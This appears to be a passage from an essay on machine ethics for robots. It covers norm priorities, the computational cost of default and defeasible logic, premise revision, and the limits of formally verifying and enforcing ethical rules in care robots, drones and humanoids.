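*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) puts a module of this kind in front of a language model. The module works out which types of action are permissible, the model chooses among them, and a guard checks the choice before the system acts. The paper's example is an AI therapist that begins with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's wishes.

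A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. Only the privacy rule applies, so the system does nothing. A human adviser then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. The next time, the patient also asks the system not to intervene. The rules about the patient's wishes and about harm both outrank privacy, but nobody has ranked them against each other, so in the most dangerous case the module permits either response and leaves the decision to the language model.

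These cases are illustrations rather than test results. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with a learning agent and one with language models. They plan a fuller evaluation.

All these systems need someone to supply the ranking. Dennis and Perea del Olmo needed three rankings for seven Covid rules and seven rankings for the twelve rules about Mrs A. *Some Technical Challenges in Designing an Artificial Moral Agent* describes moral conflicts and priorities among norms as serious challenges for any logical formalism, and proposes a variant of default logic to deal with them. Such a logic has a place for designers to record priorities, which classical logic lacks, but the designers still have to decide what those priorities should be.

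### Harder computation

Raymond Reiter's original default logic, on which Horty built, is harder to compute with than classical logic. In 1992 Georg Gottlob determined how much harder for the version without quantifiers. The table compares the worst cases for deciding whether a conclusion holds:

| Logic, without quantifiers | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| defeasible logic | time proportional to the size of the theory |
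| classical logic | coNP-complete |
| answer set programs without "or", in every answer set | coNP-complete |
| default logic, in every set of conclusions | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Π₂ᵖ is one level above coNP. Even if a robot could answer every classical question instantly, default reasoning could still take exponential time, as far as anyone knows, because the robot might have to try a huge number of combinations of rules. Baum and colleagues' procedure checks every such combination, or scenario, which is about a million for 20 rules and a trillion for 40.

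Defeasible logic is an exception, because a program can find all the conclusions of a theory without quantifiers in linear time, as Michael Maher showed in 2001. It is this fast partly because its rules contain only simple statements and their negations, which limits what it can express. For many robots that may be enough. The robot arm that had to keep a cube out of a forbidden square used a defeasible logic, and it spent milliseconds on the rules and seconds on planning.

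In classical first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any sentence that follows from the premises. But to apply a default, a robot has to establish that the default's conclusion cannot be disproved, and no program can confirm this in every case. First-order default logic is therefore not even semi-decidable, and a robot may search forever for a conclusion that does follow.

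Designers can avoid this by having the robot reason about only a finite list of things. A nursing home has a known number of residents and rooms, so a program can replace each general rule with one copy per resident. Answer set solvers usually work this way.

### Guarantees that a new rule can undo

A robot that has proved something from two formulas in classical logic can ignore the rest of its knowledge base, however large, but in a nonmonotonic logic it has to consider the rest too, because any formula might contain an exception. Inspectors who certify the robot face the same problem. Suppose they have confirmed that it never enters a bathroom uninvited, and the home later adds a higher-ranked rule about answering cries for help. They have to check again, because the robot might now enter when it hears a cry for help from a television in the bathroom.

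New facts can't remove a conclusion that rests only on facts and strict rules, so designers might want to write their absolute prohibitions as strict rules. Dennis and Perea del Olmo's version doesn't allow this, since it makes every rule about what someone ought to do defeasible.

The classical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. If the home added the rule about cries for help to a classical rule base, the old proof would survive, but a cry from the bathroom could produce a contradiction. The robot could then prove both that it ought to stay out and that it ought to go in.

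### Keeping the logic and changing the premises

David Israel objected to the whole enterprise in his 1980 paper "What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?" He held that logic concerns what follows from what, not what anyone should believe. Suppose you believe that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and then you see that Tweety can't fly. Logic shows that you have made a mistake somewhere. To decide whether to give up the generalisation, the belief that Tweety is a bird, or your trust in your eyes, you need evidence and knowledge about birds, not the form of the sentences. On his view, then, withdrawing a belief is something a reasoner does, not a kind of entailment.

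Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson worked out what this could look like for laws. In 1981 they studied legal codes whose regulations have a ranking, and how to use the ranking when the regulations lead to a contradiction. With Peter Gärdenfors, they turned these ideas into a general theory of belief revision in 1985. To revise a set of premises K by a new fact A:

1. Find the largest subsets of K that do not entail ¬A.
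2. Select the best of them, and keep what they have in common.
3. Add A.

Entailment stays classical throughout. For Emma and Max, the premises before you reach the canal are:

1. P → ○L (if you promised, you ought to meet Emma)
2. D → ○R (if Max is drowning, you ought to rescue him)
3. ¬(○L ∧ ○R) (you can't have both duties)
4. P (you promised)

Together these entail ¬D, that Max is not drowning. Then you see him in the water. All four premises are needed to derive ¬D, so giving up any one of them makes room for D:

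| Premise given up | What follows once D is added |
|---|---|
| 1, promising creates a duty | you ought to rescue Max, and have no duty to meet Emma |
| 2, drowning creates a duty | you ought to meet Emma, and have no duty to rescue Max |
| 3, the duties exclude each other | you ought to do both |
| 4, you promised | you ought to rescue Max, and you never promised |

Logic permits all four repairs. If we rank the promise rule as the easiest to give up, we get the first row, which is the right one. But deleting that rule would also remove your duty to meet Emma on any other day. Replacing it with P ∧ ¬D → ○L would be better, because that keeps the duty when Max is safe. Wright suggests the same kind of repair for the court, which could limit the statute on killers to adults. This amounts to writing exceptions into classical rules, but people add them when a conflict turns up instead of trying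 to foresee them all.

Premise revision shares the drawbacks of nonmonotonic logic. It needs a ranking, it can leave several repairs open, and Thomas Eiter and Gottlob showed in 1992 that most of the standard ways of revising premises are also Π₂ᵖ-complete. Inspectors would also have to recheck the robot after each revision. The advantage of premise revision is that changes are visible, whereas in a default theory an old conclusion can disappear without anyone having changed a rule. At any moment the robot has a definite list of premises and ordinary proofs from them, and inspectors can use a log to see which premise it gave up and when.

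Israel is right about where the difficult judgements lie, but a robot still needs a procedure for withdrawing conclusions, whether or not one calls it logic. For a care robot with a few rules, revising the premises under human supervision seems safer. Defeasible rules are more useful for a robot that has to respond to exceptions within seconds, with nobody available to approve a revision.

Bringsjord's own group has moved toward logics that let conclusions be withdrawn. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider a machine that has to make an ethical decision using reports from several other agents. One agent says that a statement is true, another that it is false, and a third that the machine should believe neither. Under classical logic, accepting the first two reports would let the machine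 prove anything.

They therefore require a reasoner that is defeasible, and "hence" nonmonotonic, and that can keep reasoning while it resolves some inconsistencies and tolerates others. The reasoner weighs competing arguments by strength, and they demonstrate it on a single scenario. They still insist, as the group did in 2006, that a machine be able to check every step of an argument. Such a check can confirm that each step follows an approved pattern, but not that the conclusion will still hold after the next report arrives.

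## Checking that the finished robot obeys its rules

Before a nursing home lets a robot near its residents, someone has to establish that the robot will obey its rules. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing, because software that has passed every test can still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover.

Tests can cover every case of a small rule. The compiled curtain rule depends on three true-or-false conditions, so it needs only eight tests. A rule with 30 conditions would need more than a billion, which is impractical. A proof covers every case that its premises allow, including cases involving future residents.

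Some testing is still involved. Bringsjord and colleagues ask how anyone knows that their method works, and answer that they have implemented and demonstrated it. People also trust theorem provers largely because the provers have worked so far. But a prover that many people have used on many problems is easier to trust than a newly written robot controller.

### A guarantee that survives new rules

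Classical logic has a further advantage for inspectors. Suppose Maria is allergic to penicillin, and the rule base contains these two lines:

1. ∀x (Penicillin(x) → ¬MayGive(x)) (the robot may not give Maria any kind of penicillin)
2. Penicillin(amoxicillin)

The inspectors prove ¬MayGive(amoxicillin) from these formulas. Because the logic is monotonic, the proof stays valid no matter what formulas anyone adds later, and the inspectors never have to read the others. This is the best argument for using a monotonic logic in a robot.

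Now the home adds a rule that the robot may give Maria whatever a doctor prescribes, and a visiting doctor who has not read her notes prescribes amoxicillin:

3. ∀x (Prescribed(x) → MayGive(x))
4. Prescribed(amoxicillin)

The old proof of the safety property is still valid, but lines 3 and 4 imply the property's negation, MayGive(amoxicillin). A robot that may do whatever it can prove permissible may now give her the tablet. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the robot can also prove MayGive(bleach).

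As with the curtain rules, the contradiction appears only when the facts arrive.

Because the logic is monotonic, the inspectors' old proof stays valid when a rule is added. But if the enlarged rule base is inconsistent, the opposite conclusion can be proved too. So after every new rule, the inspectors have to check again that the rules are consistent with any facts the robot might record. This can be harder than the original proof, because in full first-order logic the check may never finish unless the designers limit it to a fixed list of residents and drugs.

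### What else somebody has to check

Even with consistent premises, the proof shows only that a formula follows from other formulas. Before anyone can conclude that Maria is safe, they need to know that:

- the robot can obey all the rules together in any situation it might meet
- the robot's program does what the rules require
- the robot's model of the world is accurate, so that it doesn't mistake amoxicillin for paracetamol
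- the rules mean what their authors intended

These checks need different methods, and a robot can pass one and fail another.

### A robot that steps into someone's path

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, worked mainly on whether the program follows the rules. They believe theirs is the first robot whose ethical reasoning anyone has formally verified. It is a small humanoid robot that follows a version of Asimov's laws. In their experiments it shares an arena with a dangerous object, a safe object, and a second robot that plays the part of a human. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

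1. Its ordinary controller suggests tasks, such as walking to one of the objects.
2. A simulator predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human.
3. If the human would come too close to danger whichever task the robot chose, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the human's path.
4. A decision module compares the tasks by Asimov's laws, in order of priority, and picks the best.

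In the trials, the robot avoided the dangerous object when left to itself, walked up to it when ordered to, and delayed obeying an order so it could first block the human's path. The paper describes one representative trial for each of five set-ups.

Besides running trials, the team used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. It gave the decision module every possible combination of inputs and checked three properties, one for each law. For example, the robot must not reject a task that would bring it closer to where it was ordered to go unless that task would put the human in more danger than the one it picks.

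| Tasks to choose from | Impossible inputs excluded? | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | no | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| three | no | unknown | stopped after a week |
| three | yes | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The third task makes so much difference because the checker has to cover every way each pair of tasks can compare on every measure. Two tasks allow at most 216 combinations of inputs, while three allow about 2.5 million.

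The "impossible inputs" are circles in which task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 is better than task 3, and task 3 is better than task 1. Given such a circle, the robot finds no best task, so it picks none. To prove that the robot always picks a task, Bremner and colleagues therefore had to assume that circles never occur. They support this assumption with an informal proof, and it seems safe because the robot is comparing distances and times. They also point to a method for monitoring such assumptions while a robot is running, so that the robot can react if one fails.

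The model checker handled at most three tasks, but in the rescue trials the robot chose among five, two from its controller and three from its planner. The result probably extends to five, because the best task has to beat each of the others one by one, though model checking did not establish this.

The checker also examined a model that a program had extracted from the robot's Python code, not the code itself. Extracting the model automatically is an improvement on earlier work on a related robot, where the verifiers wrote the model separately and a version of it gave very different probabilities from those found in the experiments.

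The proof assumes that the simulator's predictions are correct. In the simulator, people walk in straight lines towards an object, do not know which objects are dangerous, and stop when the robot is within half a metre. If a real person stepped around the robot instead, the prediction would be wrong, but the proof would still hold. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

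The paper also shows how easily a formula can fail to mean what was intended. Its formulas for the first and second laws use the same sign to compare how two tasks affect the human's safety. If the sign means "is safer than", the formula for the first law is wrong, and if it means "is more dangerous than", the formula for the second law is wrong. This is probably a slip in the printed version, because the model checker would have rejected either mistake, though it would not have rejected a wrong formula that happened to be true of the robot.

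### A drone and a dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues check an earlier stage, the design of the control software. Engineers draw the design as a diagram of states and transitions. A program translates the diagram and a SLEEC rule into a formal language for timed events. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rule forbids.

Five experts, from fields including law, ethics and psychology, wrote most of the rules for a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. After the experts removed the conflicts and redundancies that the tool found, the drone had nine rules and the dressing robot about 16. Many of these concerned abilities that the designs lacked, which left two rules to check for the drone and five for the dressing robot. Each design broke one of the rules it was checked against.

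Under its rule, the drone had to go home when its battery was critical, unless somebody was nearby and the temperature was very high, in which case it had to sound its alarm. The engineers had to change the original design because it sent the drone home without checking again for people.

The dressing robot's failure was harder to see, because it arose only when two rules applied at once. The engineers had given the robot one minute to reach support after a fall. If the user gives up on getting dressed, another rule makes the robot wait two minutes for her to agree to a second attempt before it calls support. The robot cannot obey both rules if she falls and gives up at the same time. A domain expert considered the one-minute deadline too strict, so the proposed repair was to relax it. That removes the conflict, but it lets the robot take longer to get help for someone who has fallen. An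 exception to the two-minute wait for falls would have been better, especially as the printed rule about falls also sets a limit of one minute.

That rule is also very likely not what the experts intended, although the checker correctly proved that the design obeys it. It requires the robot to call support when the user falls, "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency". Most readers would take this to mean that in an emergency the robot should call even without her assent. In the SLEEC language, however, an exception with no response of its own cancels the duty, and the last true exception takes precedence. So in an emergency the rule does not require the robot to call anyone.

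Checking one rule at a time keeps some of the benefit of monotonicity, because adding a rule cannot undo the result for an old one. If the design hasn't changed, the engineers have to check only the new rule. This method also avoids the problem with the penicillin rules, which is that any statement follows from a contradictory rule base. If two rules conflict in a situation that the design can reach, the design has to break one of them and fails the check for that rule.

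The results have limits. A drone that never started its camera would pass every rule that starting the camera triggers. The checker also needs finite ranges of numbers, so if the engineers let the temperature vary only between 0 and 35 degrees, the checker would not examine what the drone does above 35. The two checks on the drone took 14 seconds, and those on the dressing robot about 14 minutes, but long deadlines and complicated designs can produce too many states to check. The proof covers only the design, so somebody still has to show that the finished software follows it.

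### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Getir Yaman and colleagues point out that nobody can fully verify a robot in advance if it learns or adapts in use. The alternative is to enforce the rules while it works. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a separate program called an enforcer receives the current conditions from the robot, evaluates the rules, and sends back any duty as a task that overrides the robot's own plans. The rest of the robot's software can then be arbitrarily complex, but the enforcer can't guarantee that it will report conditions accurately or carry out the tasks it receives, and both are necessary.

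The team tried this with the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot. They generated 750 random sets of conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected duty every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104.

These test results are encouraging, but they are not a proof. If the true failure rate on cases like these were above 0.4%, a run of 750 successes would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The tests could still miss rare faults. Suppose a fault appears only when ten true-or-false conditions each have one particular value, and both values are equally likely. It would appear in about one random case in a thousand, and 750 tests would miss it nearly half the time. Faults that depend on only two or three conditions, like the conflicts that Feng and colleagues found, would almost certainly show up.

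The test program supplied the conditions directly and replaced the robot's motors, so the experiment did not test perception or movement. The expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses. Under that interpretation, a patient who is awake and at risk of dangerously low blood sugar gets only a reminder to eat, and this response would pass the tests.

The paper concludes that the enforcer always returns the robot to an "ethics-respectful" state. It defines this as a state that triggers none of the rules, assuming that the rules are complete. The definition needs this assumption because designers could otherwise make a robot count as more ethical by deleting its rules.

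The team checked whether the rules were right by interviewing four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. The interviews improved the rules. For example, if a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot now asks before leaving it open. However, all four researchers worked in areas related to computer science, and the team did not interview patients or nurses, who might have noticed different problems.

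To catch conflicts, the designers list pairs of duties that exclude each other, such as opening and closing the same door. A simulator then runs the rules on random inputs to check whether both duties in a pair ever arise at the same time. This is also testing, and it can find only the conflicts the designers have listed.

The team's demonstration on the humanoid robot ARI covered only the exercise rule, and the prototype cannot yet handle that rule's one-minute wait.

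People can upload new rules while the enforcer is running. That makes it easy to correct a bad rule, but also easy to run a set of rules that nobody has tested.

### Judging a claim that a robot is "provably ethical"

A reader who meets this claim can ask:

- What is the proved statement, in plain English? "It picks the best of the options it has considered" is much weaker than "nobody gets hurt".
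- Is the proof about the running program, a model of it, or a design, and how do the engineers know that these match?
- What does the proof assume about people, sensors and the range of possible situations, and does anything warn the robot's operators when an assumption fails?
- Has anyone shown that the robot can obey all its rules together in every situation it may meet, and repeated the check since the last change?
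- Would a robot that did nothing also pass?
- Who compared the formulas with what the rules were supposed to mean, and did they work through particular cases, including emergencies?
- Which parts of the claim rest on tests, and who decided what the right answers were?
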